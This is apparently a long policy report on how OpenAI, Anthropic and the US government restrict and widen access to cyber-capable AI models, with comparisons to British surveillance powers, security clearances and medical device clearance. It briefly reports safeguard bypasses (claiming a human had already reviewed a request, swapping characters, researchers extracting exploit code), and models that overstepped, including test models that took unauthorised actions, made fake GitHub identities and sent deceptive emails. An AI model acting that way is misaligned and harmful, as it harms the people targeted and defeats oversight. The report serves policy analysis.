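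The filters stay on after approval until an administrator enables Daybreak for chosen users or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's programming tool, Daybreak is still off by default, and users have to turn it on for a request. An approved engineer who uses the app for ordinary programming therefore keeps the ordinary safeguards. The switch offers little protection against someone who has stolen the engineer's login, since the thief can turn it on too.

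OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also limits access to members of a named internal workspace or to an enabled internal project. A company that wants to serve its own customers has to join the partner programme, in which OpenAI helps it build and test the service, including its safeguards. However, OpenAI's help pages state no limit on the number of users in either Daybreak tier. A large company could enable Daybreak Red for hundreds of employees, whereas Anthropic would limit it to 75.

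GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest conditions. A customer's organisation needs separate approval for the model, OpenAI verifies the organisation's security setup, and API requests must come from approved network addresses. Johnson reports that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for something high-risk.

OpenAI left another control optional. In August it strongly encouraged customers using Codex to switch to a mode that reviews actions needing extra permissions before the model carries them out, and it changed the app's defaults to promote the mode. This guards against a model that goes too far while working for an honest user, as OpenAI's own models had done in the Hugging Face breach a month earlier.

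### One error can affect many accounts

In the first calculation, accounts fail independently, but a fault in the developer's own checks can affect many at once. By 20 August, OpenAI had corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and asked those users to apply again. Its explanation suggests that some accounts had gained access without a valid check, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this or say how many there were or whether anyone had misused them.

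Removing the accounts was cautious, but it probably shut out some legitimate users. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user describes losing access after more than a month and reapplying as instructed. The user says the new check then rejected the application and support staff could not change the result. This is only one person's report, and the rejection may have been correct.

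At the time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. By late November it let some users try again, but support staff still couldn't overrule a decision. A larger programme will sometimes have to remove groups of accounts, and it would be easier to do so promptly if honest users had a way to regain access.

### What the companies take on trust

Anthropic asks organisations to declare that they have the required security controls. It can enforce some requirements itself, such as key expiry, but it has no direct way to see whether a customer has run background checks or controls the devices its staff use. OpenAI also relied on declarations when it introduced stronger sign-in rules in May. Individuals with access to its most capable and permissive models had to turn on its advanced account security, but organisations could instead declare that their own sign-in system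 resisted phishing.

Developers have practical reasons to rely on customers' declarations. A bank already has its own sign-in system, and replacing it for one supplier would be expensive and might make sign-in less secure. A declaration also gives the developer clear grounds for removing a customer that lied. But a declaration can become false without anyone lying, for example if a company meets every requirement when it applies and six months later hires a contractor who works from a personal laptop.

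Anthropic could estimate how common false declarations are by inspecting approved organisations at random. If it inspected 60 and found every declaration true, it could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 5% of approved organisations had made false ones. The help page describes no such inspections, though the separate terms that applicants accept may provide for them.

Earlier members may also have made weaker promises than new ones. When Anthropic introduced the tiers, it left the security requirements for existing members' current access unchanged. OpenAI required existing individual users to adopt hardware keys but moved the deadline from 1 September to 1 October. A month's delay proves very little, and some users may have needed time to buy a key. The deadlines are worth watching because they are among the few parts of these programmes that let outsiders compare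 what a developer announced with what it did.

### Where the developer sees less

Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. These records let reviewers compare several requests, which can reveal some attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed. Each request may look like ordinary research, and only the sequence suggests an attack, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains. Under zero data retention, OpenAI's existing safety systems evaluated each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), so they could miss such an attack.

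Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule during 2026. In April, *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its verification programme, excluded organisations with zero data retention. In July, they could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention on. From October, organisations with an existing exemption could take part without retention. Over those six months, the programme also gained Mythos and a tier for offensive work.

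Anthropic doesn't extend the exemption to products that serve customers, and the exempt organisations may be among those it knows best. But it now loosens the filters for some customers without the records it required in July, and it has not published evidence that these customers misuse the models less.

Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support it. Anthropic has therefore opened the programme on Bedrock only to organisations with a retention exemption. This is consistent, because those customers would not have had the usual human review anyway, but it means that everyone who uses the programme through Bedrock does so without that review.

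Access through other companies' platforms raises a similar problem. Approved customers can use Defense Access and Red Team Access inside coding tools that run on Claude, but Anthropic keeps Specialized Access off those platforms. Customers must link their platform account to an Anthropic account, so Anthropic knows who holds the approval. Linking doesn't show whether the platform is sharing one login among several people. After approval, customers can also link more cloud accounts without applying again, so the number of channels can grow without a new decision.

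Both developers are working on ways to detect misuse without keeping customers' data themselves. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores requests and answers in the customer's infrastructure and runs automated monitoring on them there. It was not generally available in early December. Anthropic would have to make sure a dishonest customer can't delete or alter the records before the monitoring runs.

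OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August. By late November, OpenAI required it for projects with zero data retention to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's help pages list this requirement only for that model, although GPT-5.6-Cyber also completes nearly all the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

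Either system would clearly improve on judging each request alone. But a reviewer may learn from a signal that something is wrong without seeing what the user was doing. The developer might then have to ask the customer for details, which works if an outsider has stolen an employee's login but not if the customer itself is the attacker.

### Approvals that carry on

The companies differ most in how they treat new models. Anthropic extends its tiers to future models, whereas OpenAI has tied more of its access decisions to particular models. Approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber did not include Daybreak Red, and approval for Daybreak Red does not include GPT-6 Cyber. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on GPT-6 Sol but generally not on the later GPT-6.2 Sol.

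OpenAI doesn't require separate approval for every model. Organisations with Daybreak Red get looser filters on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol without the separate approval that GPT-6 Cyber needs. Still, requiring it for the most specialised model gives someone a chance to refuse access when that model changes.

Neither company's help pages give an expiry date for approvals or require members to renew them. For Anthropic, this is based on the 2 December version of the page, and the programme terms may contain such a rule. The closest OpenAI comes to an end date is 1 February 2027, when it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API. Customers approved only for that model will then lose access to it because the model is old, not because OpenAI has reconsidered their need for it.

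If access does not have to be renewed, ending it depends largely on the developer's right to withdraw it. Anthropic's October rules set no conditions on that right. The December wording lets the company narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies, and makes serving customers without approval grounds for removal. OpenAI can also limit what users can do without removing them, because it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

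These powers deal with misconduct, and OpenAI's automatic checks deal with lapsed account security. Both are less suited to a member who has done nothing wrong but no longer needs the access, such as a company that closes its red team or a bug hunter who takes a job outside security. If the account stays secure and raises no flags, the published rules set no fixed date for reviewing whether the member should still have a model that can write exploits.

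## What happens when a government decides who gets access?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely chose the users of their restricted models themselves. In June the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit a third model to customers officials had approved. Each intervention delayed wider access by a few weeks. The government's role had begun with testing, but by October officials were helping to decide who could join Anthropic's most permissive tier.

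### Testing came first

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let government scientists test their models. The scientists now work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In May 2026 the center reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never been able to use, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

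Rozen and Godoy report for Reuters that Anthropic gave CAISI released and unreleased models, along with documents on their known weaknesses and safety mechanisms. The testers found that they could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already done a review, or by swapping characters in a request. With OpenAI, they examined a flaw in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. CAISI didn't need any say over either company's customers to make these useful findings.

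Outsiders may now learn less from such tests. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) concerns reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings.

### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

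The order's 30 days come before even the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. It rules out compulsory licensing, creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and has no expiry date.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the think tank Abundance Institute, objected that developers can't see or contest the classified test. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes him: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." It also reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the cut to 30 days would let developers comply without delaying releases.

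The difference matters because downloadable models trailed closed ones by only 4 to 7 months in AISI's cyber tests. If the review delayed defenders' access for its full length, 30 days would use up about 14% to 25% of that lead, and 90 days would have used up 43% to 75%. Less of the lead would be lost if officials tested the model while the developer was still doing its own checks, which is presumably what Sacks had in mind.

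### Two models go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it received a compulsory export-control directive from the government barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

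The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often.

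On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). Anthropic's partners abroad had to wait longer, so the government had changed who could have the model as well as when. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

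On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and said only a small group could use it at first, at the government's request. The group had about 20 members, whom OpenAI didn't name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

Accounts differ on how much the government decided. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that the company chose its customers and informed officials. The Next Web (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer, which would mean they could also refuse it.

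Officials were also acting before their own rules were in place. The June order included plans for joint selection of partners, but the framework for it was not due until August. The order's classified test covers only hacking, but Quartz reports that the federal government had also scrutinized Sol's abilities in biology and general programming.

OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" and called its own participation a short-term step. For this model, the step did prove short-term. CAISI evaluated Sol, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the public got access to the model in July. Federal customers got access to the GPT-5.6 models in August through a government-authorised service.

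### A partner list with no public criteria

The process continued after Sol's release. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration was deciding which organisations got the latest models. One of them said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases through company programmes. A White House official denied this and said the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

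CNBC also reported that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving access. Under the June order, the clearinghouse was supposed to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, while developers and officials were to choose trusted partners together. If CNBC's single anonymous source was right, the clearinghouse had also gained a role in controlling access within about six weeks, which would be close to function creep in Koops's sense.

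Officials finished the framework by their August deadline but didn't publish it. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees' access would be limited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict the use of unreleased models inside the company, which is where OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

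In September, companies still couldn't find out how to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The administration does not appear to have published criteria since then.

### Does government control slow the widening of access?

Government control slowed access in June, but only briefly. The public lost Fable 5 for 19 days. Most Sol customers waited until July, though some of that wait might have happened anyway, because OpenAI gave its own uncertainty about the model as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI still expanded its programme in August, and Anthropic expanded its own in October.

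Those later steps also count against CNBC's prediction that companies would need government approval for the partners in their programmes. Anthropic reported joint review only for its top tier, and accounts of OpenAI's August expansion mention no government list. Officials may have had more influence in private, or the approvals may have covered only models not yet released.

The government also brings in new users. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available to US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. Anthropic verifies these government teams before they get access, and they must also meet extra conditions.

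Booz Allen, a government contractor, told Anthropic that one analyst had used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that would previously have taken a larger team several months. A government that wants this capability for its own agencies has reason to widen access as well as to restrict it.

### Does the government's own role grow?

The clearest sign of growth is the difference between actions on particular models and standing arrangements.

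| 2026 | What the government did | When it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Extended testing to three more developers | No end date reported |
| 2 June | Ordered a review of covered models and joint selection of partners | Up to 30 days for each model, but no end date for the arrangement |
| 12 June | Barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 30 June |
| 26 June | Had OpenAI limit Sol to about 20 customers | July |
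| October | Joined Anthropic's review of applicants for its top tier | No end date reported |

The restrictions on particular models ended within weeks, perhaps because the companies had a strong interest in ending them and customers noticed the delay. Nobody has a comparable reason to push to end joint review of applicants. The review may be well justified, since permission to test power grids or interbank transfers affects national security. But it can outlast the concerns that led to it if no one has to renew it.

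The government also got more from developers after the June dispute. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models and safeguards, technical staff during tests, computing power for government research, and its threat reports before publication. These promises enlarged the government's role just as the emergency measure ended. The dispute may not have caused them, since Anthropic had long supported government testing and said some of this continued earlier work.

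Testing a model for danger is also different from using it. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that this could mean ordinary use through a company's service, a copy inside a government network, or testing. It also cites a New York Times report that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

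No public evidence shows that the NSA has taken a model it received for testing and used it in operations against other countries. It may have obtained Mythos under a separate June directive, which tells agencies to get the most advanced models to national security staff without delay. The June order also allows for limits on how officials use models under review. But the NSA's director decides which models should be reviewed, and the NSA wants to use those models too. An outside inspector could check whether the agency keeps testing separate from operations by examining the access logs that the framework reportedly requires.

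By late autumn, the administration was putting more emphasis on self-regulation. In September, six large technology companies signed a White House accord to monitor and audit their own models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments mainly concern what models do and how companies check them, and don't settle who may join the trusted-partner list or when officials should stop approving users.

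### Should public officials choose the users?

Public officials have information that developers lack. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has infiltrated an applicant, or that criminals are preparing to attack a particular kind of hospital equipment. CAISI can also compare models from several companies, while each developer mainly sees its own. The House Republican Policy Committee defends the June order on similar grounds, describing it as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks.

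This is a strong argument for consulting officials and letting them object to an applicant, but a weaker one for letting them compile the whole list, because the NSA is unlikely to know which open-source maintainer or regional water company would make the best use of a model.

Officials don't earn money from each customer they approve, but they have other interests. The administration wants to stay ahead of China, and its agencies want the models for their own work. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the export-control directive, but a published explanation would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

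In principle, voters can hold officials accountable in a way they can't hold a company's staff, but only if the public knows the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, said in a public post reported by Nolan that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring a bill that would have a civilian agency oversee the most advanced models.

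An official defended the secrecy to The Next Web, saying the government needn't broadcast everything that is unclassified. A better defence is that developers could train a model to score just below a published danger threshold. That may justify keeping a benchmark secret, but telling a hospital which documents it needs to become a trusted partner would reveal nothing dangerous.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to rule out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while companies outside the August meetings didn't know what was in it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models.

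The framework could also have the opposite effect, since developers outside it avoid its delays. Companies had been lobbying Anthropic for access before officials took a role, so leaving the choice to developers doesn't remove favouritism either. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for refusal would help whether officials or developers make the choice.

An appeal would help too, but the courts are slow for this purpose. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes Anthropic's lawsuits over a separate Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The company sued on 9 March and won a temporary block 17 days later. The export controls lasted 18 days, so a court moving at that speed would have ruled just as they ended. One court permanently blocked part of the Pentagon's action in August, and another upheld a second part in September. A company that officials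 leave off the partner list would have a harder case, because the June order gives it no enforceable right and it has no published criteria to cite.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, disputed the technical basis of the Fable 5 decision. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that the model posed no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the government's action had a factual basis.

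Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports him. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the test is simple and CAISI could have run it. Anthropic also says CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though no one else has reported this. The government may have had other intelligence, and it can argue that a few lost weeks are easier to recover from than a successful attack. That would justify a short pause while CAISI repeated the comparison. It is harder to see why the pause needed to last more than two weeks if the evidence was as Anthropic and Stamos describe it.

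### Britain and the European Union

Governments can examine models without deciding who gets access to them. AISI, for example, tests models by agreement with developers and has no power to block a release. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

AISI's work also shows that official testers need supervision. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's evaluations in July. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important cyber classifiers. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. If testers can work with fewer safeguards than any customer, they should first have to show that they can contain the model.

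Unlike AISI, the European Commission has the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can do so to check whether a developer is complying with the law, if the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate a serious risk. It can request access through an interface or to the source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. Its enforcement powers over such models date only from August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them. But each request has to state its purpose and reasons, while the directive that took Fable 5 offline gave neither in any detail.

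## How have limited permissions grown in other fields?

The AI access programmes of 2026 are less than a year old, so it is too early to know how their permissions will change over a decade, but other fields have longer records. Britain gave surveillance powers to a growing list of public bodies, and the United States fell behind in rechecking people with security clearances. American regulators cleared medical devices because they resembled older ones. Apple and Facebook gave other companies access that spread or lasted beyond its stated limits.

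### Surveillance powers in Britain

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 sets rules for public bodies that want to watch people covertly or find out whom they have been contacting. One part covers communications data, such as call records and subscribers' names, but not what people say to each other. The Act named the police, the intelligence services, customs and the tax authority as bodies that could obtain this data. It also let a minister add others if both Houses of Parliament agreed.

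The government tried to add more bodies in 2002 but withdrew the proposal after protests against a "Snoopers' Charter", according to Out-Law. A restricted version, the UK Government's *The Regulation of Investigatory Powers (Communications Data) Order 2003* (2003), passed the following year and admitted fire and ambulance services, the Charity Commission, the Gaming Board, Royal Mail and local councils, among others. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2003) lists 28 additions, with "local authorities" as a single entry. More than 400 councils had the power by 2012, according to the Interception of Communications Commissioner.

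The government planned the expansion in who had access. It consulted the public, Parliament voted, and the order specified which officials could request which data and for what purposes. An ambulance control room could get data only to prevent death or injury in an emergency, and councils couldn't get the location of a mobile phone. The original short list was never used on its own, because this part of the Act came into force only with the longer list.

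The Home Office also argued, in *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, that the Act gave public bodies no new covert powers and only regulated their use of existing ones. This is partly convincing, because phone companies already had agreements with public authorities about payment for such data, so some of the growth in the list reflected existing activity coming under supervision. Similarly, an AI developer that starts counting contractors who already use its model would report more users without giving anyone new access.

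Growth in the permitted uses was much harder to defend. Councils could also carry out "directed surveillance", covertly watching particular people in public places. Until 2012 a council's own manager could approve an operation, even for minor offences. The UK Government's official notes on the later reform, *Part 2*, mention concerns that councils had used the power against dog fouling and to check whether someone lived in a school's catchment area. The Independent Surveillance Review discusses a catchment case from Poole.

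Someone had approved these operations, so they were decisions in a narrow sense. But the approver worked for the body that wanted the information and had little reason to refuse, because the rule set no minimum level of seriousness. An AI programme that approves "security work" without saying which kinds would have the same weakness, even if it kept careful records.

In February 2009, the chairman of a House of Lords committee said its members were concerned about councils' inappropriate use of the powers, according to UK Parliament (2009). The Chief Surveillance Commissioner was already inspecting councils, but the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2009) stated that he had no power of enforcement.

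In 2009, the government also asked the public which bodies should lose their powers. According to the Home Office's summary of the responses, only 5% of the 222 respondents wanted any body to lose its powers, and they didn't agree on which. Councils sent 104 of the responses, so this was mostly a survey of people who held the power or worked with it.

### What happened when magistrates had to approve

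From 1 November 2012, councils needed a magistrate's approval before using covert techniques. They could use directed surveillance only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least six months, or for underage sales of alcohol and tobacco. The security minister, James Brokenshire, said in the UK Government's *Local authorities' use of surveillance powers curbed* that the powers "were never intended to be used for trivial matters".

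Official counts of directed surveillance authorisations fell steeply. The figures for 2012–13 and 2013–14 come from the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2014). Those for 2017 come from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which later took over the inspections.

| Period | Law enforcement | Other public bodies |
| --- | --- | --- |
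| 2008–09 | 16,118 | 9,894 |
| 2012–13 | 9,515 | 5,827 |
| 2013–14 | 9,664 | 4,412 |
| 2017, projected from nine months | 5,989 | 1,554, including 310 by councils |

Authorisations by the other public bodies fell by 84% over the whole period. The new rule requiring magistrates' approval probably doesn't explain all of that fall, because authorisations by law enforcement agencies, which didn't need the approval, fell too, by 63%. By 2012–13, when the rule had been in force for only five months, authorisations by both groups had fallen by 41%.

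In the next year, the other bodies' total fell by 24% while law enforcement's rose by 2%. Even this is weak evidence that the reform caused the fall, because the Department for Work and Pensions, a national department outside the councils' new rule, accounted for 73% of the other bodies' authorisations that year. The department had also taken over some benefit fraud investigations from councils, so part of the councils' decline came from surveillance that the department now authorised instead.

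The Commissioner, Sir Christopher Rose, wrote that the decline "may, or may not" have resulted from the magistrates' role. Councils had told his inspectors that surveillance was becoming too expensive to justify. But one borough had authorised 47 operations between 2010 and the reform, and none in the 16 months after it, which suggests that the new rule deterred some councils.

Magistrates received 517 applications in 2013–14 and rejected 26, or 5%. The low rejection rate may mean that councils had stopped sending weak applications, or that magistrates were approving almost everything. Rose reported that one magistrate had given approval retrospectively and that another had signed a notice with the details of a different case. He wanted magistrates to have better training. A second approver makes little difference if they don't understand the request. An AI developer could easily repeat this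 mistake by sending a cyber application to a lawyer who has never seen an exploit.

The counts also leave out surveillance that nobody authorised. Covert surveillance without an authorisation under the Act isn't automatically unlawful, so a council could in theory have kept watching minor offenders without appearing in the figures. Hasan, a lawyer who writes about councils' powers, discusses the lawfulness of such surveillance. Inspectors looked for it, but Rose acknowledged that his statistics would not show it.

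Too little surveillance can also be a problem. In its 2017 report, IPCO suggested that changes in the law, work with the police and tight budgets had contributed to the decline. It worried that the public might soon think some authorities were not using the technique enough.

### Taking permissions away

Britain eventually shortened the list of bodies with access to communications data, removing thirteen in February 2015, according to *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, the report of the Independent Surveillance Review. One of them, Royal Mail, had made 119 authorisations and notices in 2013, so the government was willing to remove a body that still used its permission.

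Many councils hardly used their power to obtain communications data. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities making little use of communications data powers* reports that, by the end of 2013, 121 councils had never used the power, 172 had used it before but not that year, and 132 (31%) had used it that year. A count of approved organisations in an AI programme could likewise overstate how many use their access. Idle accounts would be a sensible place to start removing access, since their owners would lose little.

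Supervision also needs more money as demand grows. IPCO now oversees about 600 public bodies, and its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) says that applications for communications data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. Public authorities were also marking more of their applications as urgent, which put pressure on the staff who decided them. But IPCO's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4%, and it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

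### Security clearances and the missed recheck

A US security clearance lets someone see classified information. The government investigates applicants before granting one and has traditionally reinvestigated holders at intervals, because a trustworthy person can later become a risk, for example by going into debt to a foreign agent.

The recheck schedule works only if investigators can keep to it. If 100,000 people need a recheck every five years, investigators have to complete 20,000 a year. If they can complete only 15,000, the backlog grows by 5,000 a year, and the real interval between checks becomes 100,000 ÷ 15,000, or 6.7 years. If the number of holders then doubles while the number of investigators stays the same, the interval becomes 13.3 years, although the rule still requires a check every five. If holders keep their access while they wait, their permissions last longer without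 anyone having decided to extend them.

These numbers are invented, but the government did fall badly behind. The Washington Times (2019) reported a backlog of about 565,000 investigations in February 2019, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The total included both new applicants and rechecks. The share of agencies that met their time targets for rechecks had fallen every year from 2012 to 2018, so the auditors had seen the trend long before the government corrected it.

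The main correction was continuous vetting, part of a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 that began in 2018. Biometric Update describes the vetting as real-time monitoring meant to identify risks earlier. With checks every five years, a problem that began a month after the last investigation could go unnoticed for almost five years, whereas an automated search of records might pick it up within days.

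The backlog has shrunk since then. An official progress report, *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, says the government's largest provider of background investigations had about 117,000 cases in its inventory at the end of 2025, 56% fewer than in January, which implies roughly 266,000 at that point. The 2019 figure may cover more agencies, so the comparison isn't exact, but the improvement looks real.

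It is much less clear how well continuous vetting works. According to GAO, agencies have had to report vetting data to the Director of National Intelligence every quarter since 2019. When GAO checked the data seven agencies had reported for one quarter in 2024, only 14% of their data on continuous vetting was accurate and complete. That figure measures the quality of the reporting, not the accuracy of the vetting, but it means nobody could use the data to tell whether the new method was catching problems the old one would have missed.

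The computer system behind the reform was late too. A U.S. House subcommittee held a hearing on it, having already examined vetting failures in June 2024. The Defense Department aims to finish development in fiscal year 2027, but GAO found that its schedule didn't meet all the standards for a reliable one.

OpenAI's automatic checks on individual Daybreak members are a small version of continuous vetting. Software can run these checks on 50,000 accounts almost as easily as on 50, but it is poor at judging whether someone still needs access. If a company drops the periodic human check because automation seems to have replaced it, the company may stop assessing that need altogether.

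### How a hip implant passed by resemblance

In the United States, manufacturers can bring many medical devices to market through a route called 510(k) by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one the agency has already cleared, called the predicate. Manufacturers then don't have to repeat large studies for every minor design change, and patients get modest improvements sooner.

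The new device must resemble the old one, but once the FDA clears it, it can become the predicate for another. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces this chain back from the ASR XL, DePuy's artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The paper identifies 95 different devices in the implant's ancestry, going back more than five decades, including 15 femoral heads and sleeves, which form or adjust the ball of the joint, and 52 components for the cup.

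The 95 devices formed a family tree because a new implant can have several predicates. A tree like this can lead to an untested device in three ways.

**Small differences add up.** If a regulator accepts a new implant whose failure rate is at most a tenth higher than its predecessor's, and each manufacturer uses the whole allowance, the failure rate rises by a tenth with each new implant.

| Implant | Failure rate | Compared with predecessor | Compared with original |
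| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1st successor | 2.2% | 10% higher | 10% higher |
| 5th successor | 3.2% | 10% higher | 61% higher |
| 10th successor | 5.2% | 10% higher | 159% higher |

Every implant passes, but the regulator would have rejected the tenth if it had compared that implant with the original. More can go unnoticed in the real process, because it compares features and may not involve failure rates.

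**A new device can combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way.** The FDA's review of the ASR XL concentrated on three features: a porous surface that bone could grow into, metal-on-metal contact, and large heads of 57 to 63 millimetres. The heads were larger than those of the total hip implants that served as predicates, and no earlier device had combined all three features. A surgeon would want to know how a large metal ball wears against a metal cup, and comparing the implant with one earlier device that had a similar surface and another that used the same metal can't show that.

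Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many predicate devices had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some were no longer used because of poor clinical results. A new device can therefore count as equivalent to one that surgeons have already abandoned.

DePuy eventually recalled the ASR XL. Registries that record implant replacements are well suited to finding such problems because a failed hip implant usually leads to another operation. In *Cumulative Revision Rate is Higher in Metal-on-Metal THA than Metal-on-Polyethylene THA*, Huang, Tatman and colleagues (2013) compared total hip replacements in a community registry and found that surgeons had to redo the metal-on-metal type more often than the type with a plastic lining.

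In May 2011 the FDA ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hip implants to study how their products performed in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). The order was useful but late, because the people in the studies already had the implants. Ardaugh and colleagues wanted high-risk devices to go through the FDA's stricter approval route before patients received them. Redberg told UCSF (2013) that even this would not always be enough, because the stricter route doesn't always require a randomised trial.

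Approval that carries over to new AI models relies on a similar chain of comparisons. OpenAI reasoned the same way when it judged the full GPT-2 against the previous version. Also comparing each new model with the one the user was first approved to use would show the total change.

AI developers can make this comparison more easily than the FDA can. A hip implant may take years to fail, but Anthropic could run Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 on the same simulated attacks before releasing the second. The results showed that a single update can also bring a large change. The greater danger in AI may be that developers measure the change but nobody uses the result to reconsider who should have access.

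### Apple's certificates for company apps

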